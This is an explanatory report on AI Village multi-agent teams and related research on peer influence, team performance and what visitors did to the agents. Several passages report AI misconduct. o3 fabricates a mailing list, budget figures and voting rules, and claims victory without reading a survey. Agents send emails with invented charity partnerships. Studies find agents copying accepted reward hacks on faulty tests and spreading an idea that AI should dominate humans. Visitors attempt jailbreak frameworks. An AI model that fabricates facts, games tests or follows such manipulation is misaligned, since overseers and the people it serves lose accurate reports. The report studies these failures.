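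Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues directly tested persuasion between model families (*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, 2026). Two models each answered a question, such as whether a short text was sarcastic, and explained their answer. If they disagreed, the researchers showed one model the other's answer and explanation and had it answer again. They repeated each step ten times to measure how far that model's probabilities had moved. Their influence score runs from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete switch.

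The seven open models came from Meta, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI, and most scores between the larger ones were above 0.5. Google's Gemma 27B had an average score of 0.89 as a listener, so being sure beforehand did not protect it, even though it gave the same answer every time for 99.95% of the sarcasm texts when it worked alone. Scores varied more with the listener than with the speaker (standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.10). This suggests that the search for the list depended at least as much on the three agents that believed o3 as on o3 itself.

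Mixing families had no consistent effect on how easily models were swayed. OpenAI's model was harder for other families' models to sway than for a copy of itself, while Meta's larger Llama model was easier for other families to sway. The scores count every change of mind, including changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so a high score isn't always bad.

Naming the model family behind an answer can change the answer's influence, even when the answer itself stays the same. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models a question along with seven identical wrong answers, and varied the description of who had given them.

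| Who supposedly gave the wrong answers | How often models adopted them |
|---|---|
| No description | 13.3% |
| Models from the same family | 16.4% (not a significant increase) |
| GPT models | 6.9% |

GPT was the only outside family in the experiment, so the lower figure could reflect distrust of GPT models in particular. Either way, o3's three teammates all came from other families and still did not reject the list.

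Soffer and colleagues also found a possible reason why the humans failed to convince anyone. When a majority from the model's own group was wrong and a single outsider gave the right answer, models sided with the majority in 21.4% of cases, compared with 16.7% when nobody objected. These figures average several kinds of group, and the increase was smallest when the outsider was human. Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of the group effects. Village agents write down thoughts before they act, so group loyalty probably explains little of the four-day search.

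Newer models may be harder to fool. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which a Claude agent had to choose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could catch the liar by comparing reports, but nobody had warned it that a scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Claude Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

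### From a remark to a recorded fact

o3's teammates also copied its inventions into their memories. An agent that started its next session with a note about the 93-person list had little reason to ask where the list came from. The search itself probably produced more notes about it each day.

Kozobarich describes a similar case, possibly the same one, in which humans told the agents that a document they were looking for did not exist, and the agents took this as gaslighting. Their logs recorded a long search, but that did not prove that the document existed. The second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 later described the incident in a history of the Village as a moment when agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". Newer agents could pick up the mistake from that history, although Kozobarich finds that agents seldom go back to the records they create.

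*When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by an outside viewer, floomf2653, uses the Village's recordings to reconstruct the most detailed timeline of a claim entering another agent's memory. Claude Opus 4.6 had borrowed play money on Manifold, a prediction market, and on the morning of 6 August 2026 it was considering selling its bets at a loss to repay the loan. That afternoon, someone broke into its account and transferred most of its money out.

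Users of the site kept asking for repayment. At 3:24 pm, GLM-5.2, whose goal was to look after its teammates' wellbeing, decided that these messages were a coordinated pressure campaign and warned the team in the chat. At 3:57 pm, Opus 4.6 changed a reminder in its notes from disregarding spam to "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign". The next day, Opus 4.6 refused to repay the loan even if somebody gave it the full amount.

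Claude Opus 4.5 had relayed one of the repayment requests itself, but when it found the message the next morning, it did not remember sending it. The message contradicted the team's story about a pressure campaign, and Opus 4.5 concluded that somebody had impersonated it. GLM-5.2 accepted this explanation because it fitted the pattern GLM-5.2 was already looking for.

GLM-5.2's warning wasn't the only cause. The break-in gave Opus 4.6 a real reason for suspicion, and it had already refused one request about an hour before GLM-5.2 spoke of a campaign. But the new line in Opus 4.6's memory applied equally to hostile messages and reasonable ones, including offers to help it repay.

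*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this route from message to memory in an experiment. Six agents worked on a coding project, and one had instructions to spread an idea by private message. The researchers counted another agent as converted only if its memory file clearly promoted the idea at the end. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model, but not among agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, such as protecting whales, generally spread more easily.

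The researchers had used many rounds of automated trial and error to make these ideas catchy, so we can't infer from their results how often a chance remark like o3's would spread. They also found that a brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune to them.

### A claim that gives somebody a job

o3 attached its claim to an order for a particular teammate. Agents in the Village agree to nearly every request from one another, and Sonnet could comply at once by making a file. The others then had a file to restore. The humans who said that there was no list don't appear to have given the agents anything else to do.

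Gemini's email may not have included this kind of order, since AI Village doesn't mention Gemini asking anyone to put the picture on a particular slide. An email is also easier to miss than a chat message, because the chat appears in every agent's prompt, while an agent has to open its inbox to see an email.

This explanation fits both the list and the picture. Confidence alone doesn't explain the picture, because nobody had to be persuaded that it was real. The explanation is still a guess, but the organisers could test it by having an agent send the same picture several times, with and without a request to add it to the slides.

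Agents can also overlook plain information if only one of them has it. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four copies of a Claude model had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to individual agents favoured the right one. With most models, the groups chose correctly in 17% to 36% of cases, but groups of Mythos 5 did so in about 85%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

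Anthropic compares this to human groups, where people keep such facts to themselves or don't press them once the others agree. Gemini's failure to follow up on its picture looks similar, but the parallel is loose because the picture didn't contradict anything the other agents believed.

### Work that nobody picked up

Sonnet was making the slides and Gemini the pictures, but nobody seems to have had the job of combining them. Similarly, Sonnet made an audience poll for the event but never shared it.

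Unclear ownership can also lead agents to duplicate each other's work, as they did when tracking donations during the 2025 fundraiser. Tekofsky adds that the agents spent so much time on trackers, documents and reports that the organisers had to urge them to do something else. An agent can start its own tracker at once, but to use a teammate's, it has to find it, get access and trust the numbers.

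A task can go wrong even when it has an owner. In August 2025, the agents planned a project called Global Data Mosaic, in which people around the world would submit photos and environmental measurements. o3 made the sign-up form and tested it in a private browser window, where it worked. Everyone else got an error message when they opened the link.

According to an AI-written log from AI Digest, the agents tried four different links and blamed Google's servers. o3 had probably copied the address for editing the form instead of the one for filling it in. A human eventually found the right link and pasted it into the chat. The agents lost two days according to the log, but its timestamps suggest about five working hours.

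The other agents were reporting the fault to o3, which was the right agent to tell, but o3 relied on its own test. The log has no record of anyone making a second form. Meanwhile, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote code to process the answers and Claude Opus 4 built a dashboard to monitor them. When the form finally opened, most of the agents couldn't type in it because of a problem with their version of the browser.

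DeepSeek-V3.2's forecasting programs were ready to start within five seconds of GPT-5 posting a link, but GPT-5 never posted one. In its farewell report, quoted by AI Digest, DeepSeek compared the programs to "a loaded weapon" that had never received its target.

The team coped better when GPT-5 failed to publish the ballot in the January 2026 election, because the agents could vote in the chat instead. DeepSeek's programs depended on a single link that only GPT-5 could supply. Two episodes aren't enough to show that GPT-5 was generally bad at handing over work, but in both, the team's plan depended on something that did not yet exist.

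### Copying work that a teammate got accepted

Most of these cases involve mistaken beliefs or wasted effort. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether agents also copy a teammate's cheating. Each agent had to write code for a programming problem, but one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade agents from tailoring code to the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer.

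When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of four or 16, each agent could open a file of its teammates' earlier code that showed whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These teams did not mix model families. The first 14 of Vaid's 17 experiments, including this one, used only copies of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the Village's more cautious agents. Vaid then tested other models one at a time. Seeing a cheat that had been accepted made every OpenAI model more likely to cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

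The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.6 Luna. The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A cheat with no label | 64% |
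| A cheat with no label, plus a teammate's warning in the chat | 21% |
| An accepted cheat, plus a teammate's warning in the chat | 82% |

Agents may have taken the cheat's acceptance as permission to copy it. They often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, and the same cheat was less persuasive with a different label. But the file also showed them how to pass the test, which honest code could not do. That would explain why a third of the agents copied a cheat that the reviewer had rejected. The 94% therefore reflects more than deference. Agents also benefited from copying the cheat, because it got their code accepted, but gained nothing from believing o3's list.

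Warnings from teammates helped most when the system had not yet accepted the cheat. In one experiment without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and two did after a second. In the search for the 93-person list, all four agents believed the list existed, so any warnings had to come from outside the team.

Little of the cheating carried over through agents' notes. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. A false fact may survive in an agent's memory more easily than a habit because it fits into one line and the agent has more reason to write it down.

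Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested copying between model families. They trained small open models to cheat on programming tests and gave the resulting code to other models as examples. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often copied the cheats, while GPT-5.5 almost never did.

In Vaid's experiments, the OpenAI models cheated and the Claude model did not. The two studies used different model versions and different kinds of cheating, and in Hu and colleagues' tests the newer Claude Opus 5 copied far less than Opus 4.7. Neither study is a good basis for ranking whole model families by how easily a teammate can lead them into cheating.

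### How Gemini's beliefs spread, and how teammates corrected them

Gemini 2.5 Pro blamed software bugs for its own misclicks for much of its time in the Village. Tekofsky found that Gemini's reports led other agents to doubt their own computers. Kozobarich and Horwitz saw Claude agents stop attempting tasks after Gemini described faults with impressive names such as "The Phantom Edit Desynchronization".

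Gemini may not have been the only source of this belief. Other agents misclicked too, and their own failures seemed to confirm what Gemini told them. It is also unclear who kept the longest list of bugs. AI Village's *Research Robots* credits o3 with recording 26 fictional bugs, sometimes with help from teammates, while Kozobarich and Horwitz attribute 26 to a session that Gemini led. These may well be the same bugs.

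Binksmith's corrections had limited success. After he explained in December 2025 that most of the problems were user error, Gemini wrote in its memory that all the faults it had catalogued came from its own mistakes. But in a chess tournament it again blamed "game-breaking bugs" and quit. Gemini 3 Pro also doubted Binksmith's explanation and asked a human volunteer to reproduce the bugs. When the volunteer couldn't, Gemini 3 Pro recorded that it had disproved the bugs itself and did not mention Binksmith.

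By June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro believed that an adversary was attacking its computer. On 22 June, the organisers asked all the other agents to help, told them to stay true to what they thought was "logical and real", and gave them a way to control Gemini's computer remotely.

In AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 were the first to suggest that Gemini might be wrong. When Gemini wanted to dismantle its firewall, the software that blocks unwanted connections, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 strongly advised against it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told Gemini bluntly that there was no adversary. Opus 4.8 then noticed that everyone was talking at once and asked the others to give Gemini time to reply.

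The agents also proposed some simple tests. According to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), an AI-written log, Gemini successfully fetched a web page from the command line and ran a trial installation of a program. Opus 4.6 explained that the blocked connections Gemini had seen were normal for a firewall, and Gemini then formally withdrew its theory. AI Village says the breakthrough came nine minutes into the conversation, though the log's timestamps suggest the formal withdrawal came later.

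Gemini 2.5 Pro's teammates could offer it a quick test to run for itself, which the humans in the search for the list apparently had not done. Gemini 3 Pro had also changed its position only after a test. But the tests may not fully explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's recovery, because many teammates disagreed with it at the same time and the organisers had made its recovery everyone's goal.

The group had agreed on what was wrong with Gemini's theory without anyone in charge, but working that way was less effective when it moved on to installing software. Several of the 15 or so agents typed into Gemini's command line at once, garbling its commands, until Claude Opus 4.7 proposed that everyone except one chosen agent stop typing.

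A week later, Gemini's memory still contained the correction. Gemini had gone back to working on the Village's goals but was no better at them than before. It no longer believed in an adversary, and instead blamed bugs for what were mostly its own misclicks.

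## How did human visitors change the way the team worked?

In the Village's first months, anyone watching could type into the chat that the agents used to coordinate. Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that there was plenty of mischief, but that the people who stayed and wrote most of the messages were often helpful. The agents saw no label distinguishing organisers from visitors, so they had to remember that Binksmith and his colleague Zak were the ones who could fix things.

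At one point, Claude Opus 4 kept a running list in its memory of which visitors were helpful and which it should not trust. Its teammates could not read the list, so each had to judge the visitors for itself. The agents were rarely dismissive of anyone in the chat, so a friendly reply is weak evidence that an agent had accepted a suggestion.

### Help with things the agents could not do

According to AI Village, the visitor who offered to phone the library during the 2025 venue search also pointed out that the agents could book online instead. The agents started doing so, but they still wanted to phone other venues and weren't sure anyone would help them next time, so they tried to open accounts with every calling service they could think of, including Google Voice and Twilio. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still trying to get into another service, TextNow, after the team had settled on a park and no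 longer needed to phone anyone.

After o3 invented a budget, visitors also reminded the agents that they had none. It is unclear how much these reminders helped, because the agents turned to free venues when Claude 3.7 Sonnet learned the price of a commercial one.

Another visitor suggested that venues were ignoring the emails because the signature "Claude 3.7 Sonnet" made them look like spam. The agents gave themselves human names, but the team still didn't get a venue. o3 became Olivia Zhao, and its teammates began to call it Olivia in the chat.

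Visitors helped most when they could see the cause of a problem that an agent had misunderstood. On 30 June 2025, during the merchandise contest, Opus 4 had spent more than 75 minutes on a "Create store" button that did nothing. According to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, an AI-written log, a visitor called paleink noticed that the shop's name was too long. Opus shortened the name, published its first product and reported a sale the same day. It later won the contest. Opus might have found the length limit on its own, but this is the clearest case of one visitor's message affecting a result.

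Such lessons didn't always last. A week before "Resonance", visitors taught the agents to paste links instead of typing them from memory, according to AI Digest's AI-written log. On the evening of the event, o3 still took more than an hour to paste one into the chat.

### Extra jobs

During the 2025 fundraiser, visitors asked for four-day itineraries for Warsaw, suggested breaks to play Wordle and inspired the agents to try to set up a page on OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for adult content. Tekofsky hints that the organisers had to introduce chat moderation earlier than planned.

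Many of these requests occupied only the agent that received them. When asked, o1 wrote a small browsing script and switched to Portuguese or Polish. When people told it to focus, it apologised and went back to work, according to its AI-written profile from AI Digest.

Other suggestions from visitors spread to teammates. When a visitor proposed a mascot for "Resonance", Opus 4 designed a character called Kibo-chan and Gemini 2.5 Pro made its own version with an image generator, but the event used neither. There is no sign that anyone had to tell the two agents to return to their other work.

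On the evening of the reading, a visitor suggested that the agents order food for the audience. Schiavo, who was hosting, proposed cheese pizza, and Opus tried to order it, although the team had no money. A few minutes later, some cheese pizzas arrived. They were leftovers from an unrelated running group nearby, and an audience member told Opus in the chat that it hadn't ordered anything. Without that message, the agents could easily have recorded the pizza as a success.

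A visitor's suggestion could also create a new role. On 16 July 2025, at the start of a holiday between goals, a visitor proposed a tabletop role-playing game. o3 volunteered to run it and made up a heist in which Opus and Gemini played characters. The role let o3 direct its teammates in a setting that called for invention. The game was harmless because the agents had no goal to neglect.

### Attempts to redirect the team

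Some visitors wanted to change how the agents thought about their work. In June 2025, a visitor called UnusualSquirrel introduced "7D OS", which sorted the agents' work under seven headings such as Mind, Void and Spirit. o3 adopted it. According to AI Digest's AI-written log of that week, o3 claimed that the team had become 18% faster and had been tracking "Mind/Body/Voice metrics since March", although the Village didn't exist in March.

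When questioned, o3 admitted that the document with these figures was only in its private drafts, and Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet confirmed that they had never seen it. Three other visitors warned that the framework was a jailbreak, an attempt to talk a model out of its usual rules. The agents immediately dropped it, so visitors had both caused and ended the diversion.

Visitors spread the "Liberation protocol" during the preparations for "Resonance", according to AI Village. This is probably the same episode as one in the AI-written log, in which the agents lost hours to people who posted philosophical texts about "AI consciousness liberation". Neither account includes the names of the agents that engaged with it or an explanation of how they got back to work, so we can learn little from the episode about who followed whom.

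On 27 June 2025, the second day of the merchandise contest, visitors falsely announced that squirrel products were up 225% and that a presidential decree had subsidised Japanese bears. Gemini 2.5 Pro recalled in *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* that it had been planning a picture of a neural network blooming like a flower. It immediately dropped this idea for a bear in the style of a Japanese woodblock print. When the visitors moved on to goldfish, Gemini stayed with the bear.

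The organisers wrote in a note on that post that Gemini was the only agent that followed through on the tips. According to the AI-written log, Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made a "Squirrel Squad" shirt, though it may have designed the shirt without selling it. The log also states that Gemini never listed a product, but the official results show that it had four orders and a profit of $22. Its profit was the lowest of the four agents', mostly because of its misclicks. Nobody persuaded Gemini to give up the bear, and there is no evidence that flowers would have sold better.

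### A leadership vote that visitors suggested

Visitors had their largest effect on the team's roles at the end of the "Resonance" project. o3 had named itself ops lead and kept issuing orders. Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that the agents decided to vote on whether to keep o3 in the role, and that he thought visitors had suggested the vote.

Opus 4 voted for a new leader and Claude 3.7 Sonnet voted to keep o3. Gemini had technical trouble and missed the deadline. o3 then announced that it would stay leader because the stated rules counted a missing vote as a vote for the current leader, but no such rules existed. Binksmith wasn't sure whether o3 was scheming or had again made something up in a businesslike way.

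The agents next surveyed people who had attended the event. o3 declared itself the winner without looking at the responses. Sonnet checked them and found that the respondents wanted the leadership to rotate, which led to the rota of June 2025. Their preference took effect only because Sonnet read the responses. The agents might never have questioned o3's title if outsiders hadn't raised it, since none of the followers of the 2026 fine-tuned leader called a vote.

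### Were some families easier to distract?

Tekofsky found that visitors could distract all the agents in the first fundraiser. Her examples are Claude 3.7 Sonnet making Arkanoid-style video games, Claude 3.5 Sonnet watching cat videos and Gemini 2.5 Pro teaching maths in Spanish. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also briefly explored the connection between effective altruism and the video game maker EA Sports.

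Counting such episodes would not give a fair ranking, because visitors chose whom to address and what to ask for. Claude agents appear in many of them, but they were also half the team for most of this period. Opus 4 accepted the mascot, the pizza order and a cat-video break. When a visitor suggested it act like a "dark overlord" in the merchandise contest, it did so for days until Binksmith asked it to stop.

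The agents differed in how they used visitors' attention. The two Claude agents asked people in the chat to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, and viewers did so. At the time, o3 was stuck on a CAPTCHA that required finding a toy airplane. A Claude agent also asked for help with the library call, while o3 insisted that it could manage. When a visitor's framework required data, o3 made some up. Gemini believed the market tips and changed its product.

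These patterns fit how the same agents behaved with their teammates, but they come from only two Claude models, one OpenAI model and one Gemini model in 2025. The newer models have worked almost entirely without visitors in their chat. To compare families properly, somebody would have to send the same distracting message to each agent at the same point in the same task.

### Closing the chat

The organisers closed the chat partway through the merchandise contest, some time after paleink's advice of 30 June. They wanted to see which strategies the agents would choose and how well they would carry them out without human advice. AI Village also says that the first models were so bad at using computers that they needed close guidance, whereas later ones could act independently.

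The organisers reopened the chat on 16 July, when the contest was over. The open period ran from April to August 2025, according to the same FAQ. In the message reproduced by AI Digest, Binksmith told the agents that visitors might make suggestions, which the agents didn't have to follow.

About 20 minutes into that day's session, visitors pointed out that most of the agents' T-shirts came in only one size. With no other size available, one customer had bought an extra-small shirt that didn't fit. Opus had apparently not noticed the problem in just over two weeks of selling. With coaching from the chat, it learned to click every size and set a single price. The next day, paleink explained to Gemini that a button it had reported as broken wasn't working because the price was below the cost of making the shirt.

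This is the Village's closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the agents and their shops were the same just before and just after the chat reopened. It supports the narrow conclusion that visitors were good at finding faults that the agents blamed on software. This was partly because the visitors were customers, since a buyer could have reported the sizes by email even if the chat had stayed closed.

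Comparisons across the whole year are much rougher. The table uses results from Tekofsky and AI Digest.

| Goal in 2025 | Could visitors write in the chat? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fundraiser, from April | Yes | $1,984 |
| "Resonance", May to June | Yes | 23 people came |
| Merchandise shops, June to July | For the first part | $255 profit across four shops |
| Experiment on human subjects, September | No | 39 of the 126 responses sought |
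| Blogs, November | No | 98 subscribers for the most popular |

Tekofsky concludes that human involvement helped with the early goals and that the agents later worked almost autonomously. The results fit this, but the goals can't be measured on one scale, and by November the team also had better models and longer working days. Even after the chat closed, the Village's viewers were often still the agents' audience and customers.

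Visitors weren't responsible for the agents' worst conduct, which happened during the closed period. In autumn 2025, with nobody prompting them, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to promote the team's projects. Most contained made-up claims, such as partnerships with charities, and only dozens reached a real address. The agents also continued to distract one another. During the week of blogging, for example, o3 drew its teammates into repairing old software.

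### Did the 2026 fundraiser suffer from the loss of visitors?

The organisers attribute the weaker 2026 fundraiser mainly to its smaller human audience. AI Digest thinks the audience shrank because people could no longer join in the chat and because AI agents had become an ordinary part of working life.

Some evidence suggests that followers became donors. In 2025, o1 recorded in its notes that a supporter called ConvincingLark had proposed matching other people's donations, up to $60. In 2026, one late donor was the person who had helped Gemini verify its account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. According to AI Digest's AI-written account of the campaign, donations depended heavily on individuals who came across the agents on their own.

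One outside supporter, Minuteandone, still steered the team with the chat closed. GPT-5.4 had assumed it couldn't create a YouTube channel until Minuteandone told it otherwise. Minuteandone also reported cut-off links, suggested making a game, and objected that a thank-you letter generator felt dishonest because the agents hadn't written the letters. The agents responded each time. Visitors had provided the same kinds of help in 2025. The campaign still fell short, which suggests that it needed donors more than advice.

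That fits the organisers' explanation, but several other things had changed. The models and the charity were different, the agents aimed much of their publicity at other AIs, and the organisers restricted unsolicited outreach. Any of these could have lowered the total even if the audience had stayed the same size. As AI Digest points out, the later campaign also lacked the novelty of being the first AI-run fundraiser. Viewer numbers for both campaigns, or a survey of where the donors came from, would at least show whether the audience shrank as much as the donations did.

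### The organisers' own influence

Visitors could only try to persuade the agents. The organisers wrote in the chat far less than visitors once did, but they could change which agents were on the team. They replaced three of the four original agents within about three weeks, and in November 2025 they removed o3, the agent that gave the most instructions.

The organisers' decisions also redistributed the work. When Binksmith ended the venue search in June 2025, o3 lost its main task and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could start on sign-ups and publicity. In 2026 he insisted that the agents build their leader from Kimi K2.6 after the small models had failed, and the next goal required every agent to follow that leader. The 2026 fundraisers built their games and wrote a poem to be unlocked at $500 after Tekofsky urged them to use all their creativity. Checking a claim that agents "spontaneously" took on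 a role therefore requires reading the organisers' messages as well as the visitors'.

Humans had less effect when they corrected the agents on facts. During the merchandise contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro emailed the organisers' help desk and ignored the reply, then published its plea for help. In the sabotage game of March 2026, the agents voted out the second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 after it had technical trouble. Kozobarich reports that an organiser told them the next day that the fault had been real. The agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand, and one wrote in its memory that the expelled agent had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

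## Do mixed teams work better than single agents or teams from one family?

The Village's organisers have occasionally given one of the group's goals to a single agent. According to Tekofsky, the lone agent typically did about as well as the whole group. This is surprising, since about 11 agents were sharing the work by the end of 2025, but it rests on only a few experiments, for which Tekofsky gives no scores. One possible reason is that unreliable teammates sidetracked the strongest agents, as o3 did with its imaginary mailing list.

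In another comparison, the group did better. During the 2025 games contest, agents announced in the chat which games they were doing well at. Others switched to those games and ended up with higher totals than they would have had alone. When the organisers repeated the contest without a shared chat, each agent stuck with the first game it found. Tekofsky doesn't say how many times they repeated it. The agents gained from hearing about each other's results, which didn't require dividing work or agreeing on a plan.

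Neither comparison included a team from a single family, so they can't show whether mixing families made a difference. Controlled experiments can compare mixed teams with single agents and with single-family teams separately, but most use short tasks and models older than the Village's current ones.

### When does a team beat a single agent?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams with single agents on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis and fixing software. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each alone and in four kinds of team made up of copies of itself, which gave 260 combinations.

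In centralised teams, one agent assigned the work and checked the results. Agents in decentralised teams debated as equals, and hybrid teams combined both arrangements. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and another agent joined their answers without comparing them. Teams and single agents had the same total computing budget, so a team couldn't do better just by using more computation.

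On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, single agents succeeded 34.9% of the time and centralised teams 63.1%. On planning tasks set in Minecraft, single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time, the best kind of team 34.6% and independent teams 17.0%.

The agents' logs show why. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did useful work. In finance, one agent could read regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third studied a company's operations, without waiting for each other.

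Among the Village's goals, fundraising is more like the finance tasks, while organising an event is more like the Minecraft tasks because much of the work has to wait for a venue.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams helped less when the single agent was good at the task. Once a model succeeded alone more than about 45% of the time, adding agents tended to lower the score. If this holds for newer models, it might help explain the Village's solo reruns, but nobody has measured how often a lone agent succeeds at Village goals.

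The researchers tested 13 teams that mixed models, all on web research. Only one combined models from different families. In that team, Gemini 2.5 Pro directed GPT-5 agents, and they answered 17% of the questions correctly, compared with 37% for an all-Gemini 2.5 Pro team and 34% for an all-GPT-5 team.

The team may have failed because of how Gemini 2.5 Pro directs other models, rather than because it mixed families. Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost as badly, at 18%, when it directed agents running on a smaller Gemini model. When strong and weak models from one family debated as equals, they scored two percentage points higher on average than teams made up only of the stronger model.

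### Does a mixed team make use of its best member?

A mixed team should have an advantage when its members are good at different things and can tell whose answer to use. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* with teams of four Claude and OpenAI models. Each agent answered a question alone and then told the others its answer. After four rounds of discussion with no assigned roles, each agent gave a final answer, and the majority answer became the team's.

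The table shows the results for 100 questions from each of five tests.

| Test | Best member alone | Team | Team told whom to trust | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 86.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 78.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 29.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
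| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell short of their experts by 6.3% to 41.1%. The largest shortfall was on Humanity's Last Exam. Working alone, GPT-5 got 29% of the questions right, Claude Opus 4 15%, o4-mini 14% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 12.5%. They were often right about different questions, so at least one of them had the correct answer on 47.5% of the questions. The team got 28%, a shortfall of (47.5 − 28) / 47.5, or 41.1%.

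The "expert" in this calculation is whichever agent was right on each question, which nobody could know without the answers. The team scored one percentage point lower than GPT-5 alone. On four of the five tests, the team came within two points of its best member, and differences that small mean little with 100 questions. It was clearly worse only in mathematics, by 10.5 points. Two of the four agents on that team scored much lower than the best one, at 37.5% and 33.5%.

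Discussion doubled the four agents' score on Humanity's Last Exam. A vote without discussion would have scored 14%, because three weak models can outvote GPT-5. The others must therefore sometimes have recognised that GPT-5 had the better answer.

Teams did better still when the researchers told them which agent to trust on each question, and they then beat their best member on four tests. But the researchers chose that agent using the correct answers, which a real team wouldn't have.

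The same researchers also gave teams ranking exercises that psychologists use with people. In one, agents rank 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the Moon. The error is the total number of places by which the items differ from NASA's ranking, so putting NASA's first item third adds two. One agent received NASA's reasoning, and the others learned that this agent was the expert.

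| Who ranked the items | Average error |
|---|---|
| One expert alone | 15.0 |
| Four experts together | 16.2 |
| One expert and three others, who knew which agent was the expert | 25.4 |

A team of four experts did about as well as one expert alone, so discussion itself was not the problem. The errors came from the three agents without NASA's reasoning, who kept looking for a middle position despite instructions to start from the expert's whole ranking and not to average. In one transcript, the expert explained why a portable heater should stay low on the list, and a teammate proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams whose non-experts proposed more compromises tended to make larger errors (a correlation of 0.55), and teams of eight did worse than teams of four.

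Teams of four Claude 3.5 Haiku agents, teams of four GPT-4o mini agents and mixed teams with two of each all performed worse than their expert member, so mixing families neither caused this problem nor solved it. These are small, old models, and newer ones might defer more sensibly to the expert.

The habit of compromising did make the team harder to sabotage. When the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to undermine the team, the result hardly changed. In the Village, by contrast, o3's false claims about a mailing list spread to the whole team. This may be because each agent in the experiment had written down its own ranking before the discussion, while o3's teammates had never heard of the mailing list and had no view of their own about it.

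### Which model should start?

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) compared mixed pairs with pairs of identical agents more directly. Two agents had 50 turns to find their way through a maze on a six-by-six grid, but each could see only about half of the squares. They had to describe their halves to each other and agree on every move, with no set format for their messages.

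The score was (a − b) / a, where a is the length of the shortest path and b is the distance remaining from the last valid position. If the shortest path has eight steps and the pair stops two steps from the end, it scores 0.75. The researchers tested each of 32 models alone and paired with a copy of itself, then tested some of them in mixed pairs.

Nearly all the models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone, even when the single agent had to combine the same two half-maps. Collaboration problems can therefore arise without mixing families. In one failed attempt, two Grok 3 agents both labeled squares with pairs of numbers, but one put the row first and the other the column.

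In mixed pairs, the score depended on which agent sent the first message. The pair of o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 started and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini started. Both models come from OpenAI, but the researchers saw the same kind of effect in pairs that mixed model families.

o3's opening message set out a system of coordinates, gave the starting position and asked for the missing squares. GPT-4.1 mini explained only what the symbols on its map meant. When it went first, o3 partly copied its looser style and no longer tried to establish the whole map. The effect was strong enough that o3 could send a single opening message, hand over to a weaker model and still raise the score substantially. Bringing o3 in later helped less. The Village agents who trained a leader in May 2026 also built on the first proposal, GPT-5.5's description of a manager, although nobody has tested there whether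 a different opening would have changed the result.

Mixed pairs usually scored no higher than the stronger model did with a copy of itself. Some pairs, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with GPT-4.1 mini, scored lower than either model did with its own copy. Flash-Lite also gained nothing from working with the stronger GPT-4.1 but did well with Gemini 2.5 Flash, perhaps because it worked more easily with a model from its own family. Claude Sonnet 4 was the main exception. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 each scored higher with Sonnet than with a copy of themselves, though the differences were within the margin of error.

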